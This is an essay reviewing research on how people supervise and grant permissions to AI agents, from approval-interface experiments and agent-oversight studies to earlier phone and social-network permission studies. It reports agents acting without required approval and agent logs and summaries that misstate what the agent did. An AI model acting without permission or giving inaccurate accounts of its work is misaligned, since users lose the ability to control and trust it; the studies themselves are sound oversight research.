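Participants in the experiment had nothing to lose. A public post about a trip can alert burglars to an empty house, but the trip in the experiment was imaginary. Participants also earned the same 10 dollars whether they approved everything or refused requests carefully. Their approval rates may therefore differ greatly from what they would be with their own accounts. The differences between the groups are more trustworthy because all three supervised the same imaginary day, but they might shrink if people who had written rules became more careful once real money was involved.

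The make-up of the groups is a more serious concern. The software assigned people at random only for the first 100 submissions, which left 94 participants after exclusions: 34 in the approval group, 44 in the review group and 16 in the rules group. Yan then recruited more people for the rules group alone, bringing it to 35. The result holds without these later participants. Among the first 94, the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the approval group and 19.0 points less than the review group, which are larger gaps than in the full sample.

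But the original rules group had only 16 of the 94 people, which would very rarely happen by chance if all three designs were equally likely. The study analysed only completed sessions, so some people may have given up at the extra set-up screen. If the wariest or most particular people left, those who stayed would have approved more in any design. The number of people who started in each group would show whether more dropped out of this one.

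Even with perfect random assignment, the experiment could not show which feature of the rules design lowered its blocking rate, because the groups differed in when people decided, how broad each decision was and how many prompts appeared. Yan therefore presents the comparison as one between complete designs. An experiment in which some participants wrote rules and others received the same rules ready-made would show whether writing them had any effect of its own.

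The paper is a single-author preprint, and other researchers have not yet repeated the experiment. But Yan preregistered the outcomes and exclusions, reported that the main predictions had failed, and included the anonymised records and analysis code in the study materials. The counts of rules and approvals are easy to check. The explanation of why people chose as they did comes from exploratory analyses, as Yan acknowledges.

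### Feeling in control

Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control. They rated control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the interface on a scale from 1 to 7, and the rules group did not differ reliably from either of the other groups on any of these ratings. Yan concludes that feeling in control does not mean a system gives stronger protection.

That is right if protection means stopping overreach. But people in the rules group were right to think they had control. They had told the assistant to ask them, it had asked, and they had approved most of the overreach that followed. A rating of control measures whether people had a say, not whether they used it well. A company that judged its permission interface by such ratings would see no difference between a design that blocked 60% of overreach and one that blocked 40%.

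### When the agent asks too little or too much

Yan's assistant always followed the participant's setting, but an agent might ignore it or keep asking after the person has told it to go ahead. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied how such behaviour affects trust. A proactive agent starts useful work before anyone requests it, so it must judge how far to go without approval.

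Oh and colleagues recruited 30 students and professionals who were familiar with language models, 26 of whom had used agents. Each participant read records of four imaginary weeks in which an agent scheduled study sessions, bought groceries, arranged deliveries or prepared a workshop. The agent's work was always correct, and its behaviour varied only in when it asked for approval. In one week, it always behaved as the user had requested. In another, it kept asking for approval although the user had told it to go ahead. In a third, it kept acting without approval although the user had required it. In the fourth, it sometimes behaved as requested and sometimes did not.

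In one scenario, a user taking a language class tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. On the second day, the agent proposes a session, waits, and adds it after the user agrees. On the fourth day, it adds another without asking and then reports that it did so. The slot is free and the session is the right one. At three points in each week, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the agent if they were this user, and how appropriate its latest choice to ask or act was.

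Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the agent stopped behaving as the user had asked, and rose by 1.27 when it returned to the requested behaviour. In weeks where the agent complied, then lapsed, then complied again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated its final choice 4.71 for appropriateness. The scale's upper limit can't explain the incomplete recovery, since trust could still have risen by another point and a half.

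Participants also chose between pairs of agents. When both did equally good work, participants picked the one that respected the user's wishes about asking in 88% of comparisons. The researchers then made that agent's work slightly incomplete, for example by leaving one translation out of the study notes. When the user wanted to approve everything, 68% still chose the agent that asked over one that did complete work without asking. When the user wanted the agent to go ahead, only 15% chose the agent that did so, and the rest preferred the one that asked unnecessarily but did complete work.

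Oh and colleagues conclude that people tolerate an agent that does too little on its own more readily than one that does too much. But participants may have preferred the agent that asks first partly because its flaws were easier to correct. It shows its incomplete notes before acting, so the user can fix them on the spot, whereas an agent that goes ahead has already put them in the calendar.

People may have chosen "ask" so often in Yan's experiment partly because they regard an unnecessary question as the smaller fault, which would make that rule's failures seem mildest at the time of choosing. But trust also declined over the week in which the agent kept asking against the user's wishes. One participant wrote about such an agent, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

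Participants rated their trust in the agents on behalf of an assigned user, and their own preferences made little difference. They chose the compliant agent in 86% of comparisons when they shared the user's preference and in 91% when they didn't. The study therefore shows that people expect an agent to follow its user's instructions about whether to ask permission. It is weaker evidence of how much trust they would lose in their own agent over a calendar entry. In the language class scenario, the user had also stated the requirement twice, so a lapse looked like plain disobedience. People whose wishes are vaguer, or who never changed the settings, might forgive a lapse more easily.

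The survey also made the lapse hard to miss, because participants saw the agent's actions laid out day by day and were asked whether it had sought approval. In ordinary use, the only sign of a skipped prompt is that nothing appears on the screen. Users who don't notice the lapse have no reason to trust the agent less, so a high trust rating from real users can't show that an agent followed their settings.

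## Experiments in which people supervise a working agent

Yan's participants judged actions that the software had already picked out and described in a plain sentence. Someone supervising a working agent has to find the action first. It may be one step among dozens in a log, a line in a file of code, or missing from the log altogether. The agent also takes time to finish, so people look away.

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, people supervised working agents that ranged from real products to simulations. Most of these studies measured whether people caught the agent's mistakes, which is different from whether they would have permitted its actions, since an agent can do a permitted task badly. The two are still related, because people can't object to an action they haven't seen.

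### Flaws that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. Participants could read the code, run it with their own examples, question the agent and run automatic checks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the checks, and in the last two it had a silent flaw, meaning it was wrong but passed. Participants needed a pass to move on, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

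In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants left 43 of 71 silent flaws unfixed. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had fixed the flaw were hardly more confident.

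Few had skipped checking altogether:

| How far participants got with the flaws they left unfixed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the flaw but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the flaw but did not fix it | 4 |

In 39 of the 43 cases, the participant never recognised the problem. Most of these people ran tests and asked questions, so in an activity log they would look much like good supervisors.

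The researchers also looked for physical signs of a lapse. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and a watch recorded heart and breathing measures. The watch data did not distinguish fixed flaws from missed ones. The eye data were inconsistent. Participants made fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per minute when they fixed a flaw, but the pattern reversed among the 16 who fixed one silent flaw and missed the other.

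Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants had caught the flaw. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra minutes may have been spent fixing the flaw after they caught it.

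People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 participants who fixed one flaw and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the flaw they fixed. People who gave high ratings throughout were not necessarily more careful than others.

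Caution after a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking. One was fully aware of doing this and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize". A survey is likely to miss lapses that people don't notice.

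The share of people who fixed the flaw ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the total of 43 in 71 depends on the choice of flaws and is not a general rate for coding agents. One participant also admitted checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

### Errors in the record of actions

Many agents record their steps, with screenshots and a summary, so that people can check the work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how well this works. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

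In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

Reading an agent's log carefully doesn't help users if the log is wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use commercial agents, and the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what the screen showed. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a food order and believed it, but the browser showed two. In another case, the agent's activity list reported a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

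Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried shorter summaries. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the two designs were tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

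The third study added the list of requirements to the full record and compared this display with the original one. Each participant judged eight finished runs, four with each display, and half of the runs had wrong answers. Participants judged 77% of runs correctly with the new display (37 of 48) and 73% with the original (35 of 48).

The new display did not help people catch more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole difference came from two correct answers they wrongly rejected with the old one. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but the study was so small that this could be due to chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

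The green ticks may have falsely reassured people, because the display ticked off a requirement whenever the agent's own record listed it as met, even if that was false. A permission interface that summarises what an agent has done could have the same effect.

### Manipulative websites

An agent can also go wrong because a website misleads it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that pushes people towards a choice they may not want. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, on the other eight. To supervise, they watched a recording of the agent. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

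Tang and colleagues report that supervised runs did better on 14 of the 16 websites. Their own figures show an improvement on 10, a tie on 4 and a decline on 2. Some of the improvement probably belongs to the agent, because in an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 tricks unaided. On the other five it had stopped to ask the user, so these depended most on human judgement:

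| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Box for sharing data, already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

Each percentage comes from about 11 people. Supervision was associated with better results on four of the five, but on three of them at least half of the supervisors still failed to stop the trick.

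Participants avoided more tricks when supervising the agent than when working alone, but they noticed fewer. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of those they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked and missed the rest of the page. They often avoided a trick, even one they hadn't seen, because they were generally wary and ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

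### Wanting to see the email first

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied an action that everyone noticed, whereas people in the experiments described above had difficulty noticing what the agent did. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. The agent worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, participants rated several things from 1 to 5, including how well the task had gone, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

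| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the only task for which participants rated their wish for approval higher than their trust. That means little by itself, because a 4 for trust is not equivalent to a 4 for wanting approval. The comparison between tasks is stronger evidence. Participants wanted approval more for the email than for any other task, and each difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

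Pochampally and colleagues suggest that high stakes alone don't make people wary, but that people grow wary when an action can't be undone and others will see it. They base this on the submission check, which produced little demand for approval even though they had classed it as high-stakes and irreversible. But the agent only named the right file and looked for missing material, without submitting anything, so people may simply have wanted more control over an agent that acts than over one that advises. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which property of the email mattered.

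Similarly, blind participants in *Are We There Yet?* (2026) wanted agents that operate desktop software to confirm hard-to-undo actions, such as deleting content.

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to anyone first. Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction "delegation regret", in which people accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their authorisation. They had no rating scale for regret and inferred it when a participant rated a task as successful but expressed discomfort in a written answer about the task's most confusing or risky aspect. Two researchers sorted these answers into themes. All 20 answers about the email mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 mentioned wanting a preview.

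This measure probably overstates regret. The question asked participants what was confusing or risky, so even satisfied participants had a reason to name a fault. One wrote that sending without a check "might be risky" but that the agent "did a good job", which sounds more like advice for next time than regret about this email. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have been about how well the agent did the task.

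The task called for the agent to send the email, so sending it was not overreach. These students wanted the email sent, but they also wanted a say just before it went out. One participant acknowledged having told the agent to send the message and still thought it should have waited for a review.

### What an approval can't show

An approval can mean that the person saw the action and was willing to permit it, or that they never noticed it. Let n be the share of people who notice an action, and let a be the share of those who then permit it. If unnoticed actions always go ahead:

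approval rate = (1 − n) + n × a

If 60% of people approve a lounge pass, that figure alone doesn't show how many noticed the charge. Everyone may have noticed it, with 60% happy to pay, or only 40% may have noticed it, and all of them refused. Many combinations in between would also give 60%. A clearer prompt would protect people in the second case but do almost nothing in the first.

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, some participants accepted results despite noticing problems, while others missed the problems altogether. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Another noticed that it wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted the answer anyway. Three others never noticed that the youth price was an estimate. A record of accepted results would not show which participants had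 noticed the problems.

Refusals are ambiguous too. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants rejected a manipulative page for reasons unrelated to the trick, so counting those refusals as detections would overstate how often people noticed the manipulation.

People can also notice something without understanding it. Five times in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants produced output that exposed the flaw but didn't understand it. Researchers therefore need to build into their experiments a measure of what people noticed and understood that doesn't depend on which button they pressed.

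### When to interrupt

If people miss errors in long records, an agent could stop along the way so they can check its work. Each stop takes time, but an uncaught early error can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses when to stop. For each possible next check, it estimates how long the task will take in total:

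expected time = time to check + P(no error so far) × time for the remaining steps + P(error) × time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish

The model works backwards from the last step and, at each point, picks the check that gives the shortest expected time to finish. It assigns fewer checks to more reliable agents and more checks to steps that are slow to redo.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. When they found an error, they marked the first wrong step, and the agent redid the work from there.

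Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the intermediate checks and 265 seconds without them, a reduction of 13.5%. Nearly all of the reduction came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time with the checks. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% more. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

The saving could be smaller outside the experiment, because six of each participant's seven runs contained an error, while the model's accuracy figures imply that about a third of runs would have none. The experiment shows that checks at some steps worked better than one late check, but it did not test a check at every step, which is the interface people complain about most.

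Zhou and colleagues measured time and repairs, not permission. Their checks came after the agent had acted, which works for a shopping cart because the person can remove a wrong item. But the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study needed a check before an email was sent. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

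### Growing comfort over two days

People may care less about being asked as they get used to an agent. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten people use an agent on two consecutive days to schedule four seminar speakers. The speakers were simulated and caused realistic problems, such as not replying or asking to present by video. The agent proposed plans and drafted emails, learned from the participant's edits, and stopped to ask when a request fell outside its existing rules.

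Comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7. Comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to 4.3. Comfort with sending showed no clear change for emails that asked a speaker to clarify something, and one participant explained that the rules don't usually cover such emails. Self-reported reliance on the system rose from 4.90 after the first day to 5.75 after the second.

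The study had no comparison group, so the rules, the dashboard or familiarity alone could have caused the change. The ratings also can't show whether the extra comfort was justified. One participant planned to spend less time on the second day checking replies one by one. That is efficient if the agent keeps doing well, but checking less may also be why Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed a flaw after the agent had done a single task correctly.

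Two organisers later used the system for three real events and invited 27 speakers. They kept the right to approve every action, so even these deployments don't show whether people who say they are comfortable with automatic sending would switch it on.

### Realism and control

To measure whether people notice an error, a researcher has to know that it exists and what the right result would be. Planting errors in a simulated agent guarantees both and gives every participant the same problem. But participants expect more errors after they have just found several, and they have no money or reputation at risk.

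A live agent makes its own mistakes, which are more convincing and harder to score. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants edited the agent's plans and changed their goals midway, so the researchers had to adjust what counted as correct for each person. They used finished runs in their later studies. Tang and colleagues used recordings to avoid long waits and varying behaviour, but this meant that a participant who looked away counted as approving the agent's action.

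Pochampally and colleagues had students use a live agent but didn't compare different versions of it. Every student's agent sent email without a preview, so the study can't show how much a preview would have reduced the students' discomfort.

Choosing between planted flaws and a live agent's own failures gets harder as agents improve, because the failures become rarer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 36 participants had 216 tasks in total, 144 of which contained a planted flaw. A live agent that failed once in 50 tasks would have failed about four times across the whole study.

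## Field studies of permissions on phones, browsers and social networks

When an agent rarely does anything unwanted, a short laboratory session may not include a single case. Researchers can instead follow people for weeks on their own devices. They were already doing this with social networks and phones more than a decade ago, and they also had to compare people's settings with what they wanted. The products have changed a great deal since then, so the percentages from those studies are more outdated than the methods.

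### Asking people to confirm each mismatch

In late 2010, Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin, in *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, tested whether the Facebook settings of 65 Columbia University students matched what the students wanted to share. The study ran as a Facebook application and had four stages:

1. Participants answered a survey about privacy, including whether they thought their settings were right.
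2. They filled in a table of 12 subjects, such as alcohol, religion and family, and four audiences: friends, friends of friends, members of their network, and everyone. For each of the 48 combinations they chose "show", "hide" or no preference.
3. The application sorted their posts into subjects by keyword. It then used four test accounts, one for each audience, to see which posts that audience could open, and flagged any that contradicted the table.
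4. Participants looked at the flagged posts and said whether these really went against their wishes. They also said whether they would fix the problem.

The last stage was needed because keyword matching could put a post in the wrong category, such as filing one about a basketball shot under alcohol. The application flagged 70,402 potential violations, more than 1,000 per person, and only the participants could say which were real.

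All 65 students confirmed at least one mismatch between their settings and what they wanted to share. Of these students, 94% were sharing something they wanted to hide, and 85% were hiding something they wanted to share. Yet 95% had said in the survey that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy.

The finding that every participant had at least one violation is less alarming than it sounds, because each person could have violations in up to 48 combinations and one stray post was enough to cause one. If each combination had an independent 10% chance of a violation, more than 99% of people would have at least one. The average is more informative. Participants confirmed about 18 violations each, or 38% of the 48 combinations, which is still a lot.

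It is less clear how much these errors mattered. Participants planned to do nothing about 76% of the violations they confirmed. They planned to act in 30% of cases where they had shared too much and 15% where they had hidden too much. Madejski and colleagues concluded that Facebook's approach to privacy controls was beyond repair, but the students may not have cared much about an old post. The researchers asked whether they would fix each violation, but not why. A study of agents could include both questions to find out which mismatches bother people.

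Madejski and colleagues largely blamed Facebook's categories, which organised settings by type of data, such as photos, events and status updates. People cared more about the subject. A student who wanted to hide anything about drinking had no setting for that, just as Ruth had no setting for optional extras.

Some Facebook studies compared people's settings with what they expected the settings to be, rather than with what they wanted. *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* (Lowens et al., 2025) did this for 195 users with a browser extension and a survey. Again, every user had at least one mismatch. This measures whether people know their settings. Someone can be wrong about a setting but happy with it once they find out, or know that it isn't what they want and never change it. Researchers studying agents would need to ask people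 both what they think a setting is now and what they would like it to be.

### Permission screens that few people read

Facebook users could choose a setting, but Android users could not accept only some of an app's permissions when Felt, Ha and colleagues studied them in *Android Permissions* (2012). Just before installation, Android listed everything the app could access, and the user had to accept the whole list or give up the app.

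In September 2011, researchers asked 308 Android users what they had looked at before their last download, and 17.5% mentioned permissions. The next month, the researchers watched 25 other people choose and install a coupon app on their own phones. To avoid drawing attention to permissions, they waited until each person had passed the permissions page before asking what had been on it. Of the 24 people they counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten did not know the list existed.

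Four out of 24 is also 17%, so here people's reports appear to match their behaviour. But with so few people in the laboratory, the true figure could lie between 5% and 37%. Asking about the last download probably made the reports more accurate, since it is harder to exaggerate about one occasion than about one's habits. On a question about habits, most survey respondents said that permissions had at some time stopped them from installing an app, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe such an occasion in any detail.

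People could read the list and still misunderstand it. Survey respondents saw three permissions and picked what each one allowed from a list of options. Only 3% got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, but 53% of answers included at least one correct option. The wording caused some of the mistakes. Android put the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35% knew that it let the app place calls.

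Android has since replaced that screen, so the 17% figure is weak evidence about phones today. Researchers could still use the same method, letting people pass a screen and then asking what was on it, as a separate measure of attention to an agent's prompts.

### What repetition does to attention

Three of Felt and colleagues' laboratory participants said they used to look at permissions but had stopped. One had worried about apps that requested her location, until so many did that she stopped worrying. The researchers suggested warning fatigue as a possible cause. Psychologists call the underlying process habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. But people might also reasonably stop reading because they have learned that the screen never contains anything useful.

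*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) isolated the effect of repetition on how people respond to warnings. Participants responded to the same pop-up dialog either a few times or many times, and then a piece of text inside it changed. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after many repetitions as after a few. Some designs meant to draw attention to the text also lost their effect. The two that kept it forced people to interact with the text that had changed.

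An agent's prompts carry the same danger, because the layout stays the same while the amount or the recipient changes. Asking people to type the recipient's name before a message is sent might keep them looking at the name. But doing this many times a day would be very tiresome, so designers would have to save it for actions that can't be undone.

Phone studies probably understate how habituated people become to agents' permission requests, because ph, users make these decisions far less often on phones. In a six-week study of Android users by Google and Hasselt University, participants made about 17 permission decisions each, or one every two and a half days. Yan's approval group made 18 in about 11 minutes.

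### One permission, many circumstances

Once installed, an Android app could use its permissions any number of times. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) studied how apps used their permissions and how people felt about it. In autumn 2014 they gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged every time an app used a permission, recording 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% occurred while the person had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off.

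The researchers had planned to question people during the week but feared that this would make them think about security and behave differently. They instead had the phones sometimes take a screenshot when an app requested something sensitive, such as location or text messages. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots and guessed what the app had been accessing. They then learned the answer and said whether they would have blocked it.

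Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%. Their two main reasons were that the app didn't seem to need the data for what it was doing and that the data was too personal. The requests they would have blocked were also less expected, averaging 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2 for those they would have allowed.

These results fit Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting. Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, lists five properties that define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. If any of these changes, an acceptable flow may become unacceptable. A patient who willingly tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to consult a specialist,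 but not to give the same information to the patient's employer.

A phone permission names the app and the type of data but leaves out much of the context, such as when the app uses the data. Someone may let a map app use their location to find a restaurant but object if it checks again at midnight. Wijesekera and colleagues found rough evidence that context matters. Participants would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see or otherwise tell were running, and 43% of requests from apps hidden in the background.

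The researchers then tested a rule that many products now use, which is to ask the first time and apply that answer from then on. Claude Code's "Yes, and don't ask again" works similarly. When the survey asked a participant twice about the same app and permission, the answers matched in only 51.3% of cases. When the app's visibility was also the same both times, they matched in 83.5% of cases.

The first figure is very low. If people block 35% of requests and their answers are unrelated, two answers will match about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). So the first answer seems to have been almost no help in predicting the second unless the researchers also knew whether the app was visible. People may have blocked the repeated requests at a different rate from the rest, which would change the 55% somewhat. They gave all their answers in one sitting, so they had little time to change their minds.

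In a larger study, first answers were a better guide to later ones. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, by Wijesekera and colleagues, followed 131 Android users for an average of 32 days in early 2016. About once a day, the phone asked whether the person would have permitted something an app had just done. Applying the first answer to later requests matched people's actual answers 84% of the time. Participants would have denied 60% of the requests, so denying everything would have matched their answers only 60% of the time.

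Whether the figure is 51% or 84% therefore depends on the study and on which requests the researchers treat as "the same". Visibility also captures very little of a request's context. It doesn't reveal who will receive the data or what they will do with it, both of which are central to Nissenbaum's theory.

### Asking just after the event

The 2016 study used experience sampling, which means asking people brief questions on their own device just after the event being studied. Researchers can learn why people made a decision while they still remember the circumstances well.

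Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues studied real permission decisions in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017). By then, Android asked for each permission when an app first needed it. An app on the participants' own phones detected when they installed or removed an app, or allowed or denied a permission, and then asked why. The study lasted six weeks and had 157 participants. The researchers advertised it as a study of app use and did not mention privacy until the final survey. They asked about no more than three permission decisions a day to avoid annoying participants or changing how they decided.

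Participants granted 84% of requests. Their most common reason, given for 68% of the grants they explained, was that they wanted to use a feature that needed the permission. For 10%, one reason was that they wanted the screen to go away, and for 2% they didn't know they had granted anything. The most common reasons for refusing were that the app shouldn't need the permission, that it would probably work without it, and that they could always grant it later. Participants could pick several reasons, and each of these applied to about 40% of refusals. People can therefore refuse a permission to see whether the app still works, so a refusal doesn't always mean they would never grant it.

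The three Android studies found very different refusal rates:

| Study | What people were answering | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Wijesekera and colleagues, autumn 2014 | Whether they would have blocked a past request, shown in a screenshot | 35% |
| Wijesekera and colleagues, early 2016 | Whether they would have permitted a request that had just happened | 60% |
| Bonné and colleagues, published 2017 | A real prompt | 16% |

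Bonné and colleagues thought that people might be growing more comfortable with permissions, but the studies also differed in other ways. Only their participants risked losing a feature by refusing. Real prompts also usually appear when someone has just opened an app and wants something from it, while the earlier studies also asked about apps running in the background. Hypothetical questions probably contributed to the difference between 60% and 16%, but it can't be attributed to them alone.

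Bonné and colleagues also looked for regret. Participants said they minded granting a permission in 10% of cases when asked right afterward. In the final survey, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the permissions on their phones that the researchers asked about.

The two questions were different, so the figures don't show that regret nearly tripled. For example, the first asked whether people minded giving an app access to their storage, while the second asked how comfortable they would be with the app seeing their pictures, without mentioning that it already could. People had also granted some of the permissions before the study. The 29% may therefore show that people hadn't understood what "storage" included. Bonné and colleagues suggest this, though they also describe the difference as a gap between attitudes and behaviour, which is close to the privacy paradox. To measure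 regret about an agent's actions, researchers would have to ask about the same action in the same words both times.

The results of experience sampling also depend on who agrees to take part. Participants had to install an app that could read parts of their screen. Of 193 recruits, two withdrew because of this access, and another 34 never finished setting up the app. If some of those 34 were also uneasy about it, the study may have lost some of the people most likely to refuse permissions.

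### What a log leaves out

Most studies of permission prompts record whether users allow or deny a request, but users can also dismiss or ignore the prompt. In desktop Chrome, the prompt appears below the address bar without covering the page. Users can click the "x" to dismiss it or keep browsing without responding.

Harbach studied these responses using 28 days of usage data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome and 25,706 survey responses from people who had just encountered a prompt. In the usage data, people ignored 42.7% of prompts, dismissed 33.9%, allowed 14.6% and denied 8.8%.

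People allowed 14.6% of all prompts and 62% of the prompts they explicitly answered (14.6% out of 23.4%). Both figures are correct, but they would give a designer quite different ideas of how welcome the prompts were. The lower figure is also partly due to the mix of requests, since most prompts were for permission to send notifications or to know the user's location.

| Permission | Allowed without a recent interaction | Allowed after a recent interaction |
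|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 10% | 20% |
| Location | 9% | 27% |
| Microphone | 61% | 65% |
| Camera | 67% | 70% |

People allowed location requests three times as often after a recent interaction, meaning that they had done something on the site, such as clicking, in the five seconds before the prompt. The survey did not suggest that the interaction helped them understand the request. People who had just interacted with the site were not substantially more certain why it was asking, and did not find the decision much easier. Perhaps they had clicked on something like "find a shop near me" and already wanted the site to know where they were.

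The usage data cover a huge number of people but don't show what they were thinking. The survey includes only people who answered it, and those who ignore permission prompts may well ignore questionnaires too.

Logs can also record permission changes that users didn't decide to make. *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) studied how 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, changed their permissions over two weeks. An app checked their settings every two hours and, if a permission had changed, asked them why. People often withdrew several permissions in quick succession, mainly from apps they rarely used or apps that didn't need the permission to function.

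But newer versions of Android automatically withdraw permissions from unused apps and let people grant a permission for one occasion only. Prange and colleagues acknowledge that Android may have made some of the changes they logged. Without asking the user, a researcher could mistake an automatic change for the user changing their mind. The study checked settings every two hours, so it could also miss a permission that someone granted and then withdrew ten minutes later.

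The bursts of changes suggest that people occasionally review their permissions when something prompts them to, and otherwise leave them alone.

### When the agent chooses the action

Madejski and colleagues' confirmation stage would work well in studies of AI agents. A researcher could ask people for their preferences, search the agent's log for actions that seem to conflict with them, and show each person the actual email or purchase. Participants would then say whether it conflicted with what they wanted and whether they would change a rule because of it.

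Finding the opposite error, in which a rule blocks something the person wanted, would be harder. On Facebook, a hidden post still existed, so the application could find it and ask the person about it. An agent that knows it may not spend money might never propose the taxi. The researcher would need a record of what the agent would have done without the rule, perhaps from running a copy without it on the same request in a simulation.

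Experience sampling also needs some adjustment for agents. People are usually looking at the screen when they make a decision on a phone, but an agent with an "allow" rule may act while its user is asleep. A question sent just after the action would then arrive before the user knew anything had happened. It would make more sense to ask when the user first sees the result, and to record how much time had passed.

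App permissions and agent permissions differ most in what they cover. Android's permission to read text messages did not let an app send them, and the app's developer had decided in advance what the app would do with the messages it read. Users might not know what that was, but researchers could find out by running the app. An agent with permission to use someone's email can look up a booking reference, forward a contract or reply to a stranger. It chooses which to do only after it has seen the request and whatever it finds while carrying it out.

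Contextual integrity suggests that people will judge these actions differently, even though one rule covers them all. Wijesekera and colleagues could explain many phone decisions once they accounted for whether the app was visible. With an agent, the relevant facts might include the recipient, the amount, whether the action can be undone, and whether the idea came from the user or from a web page the agent had read.

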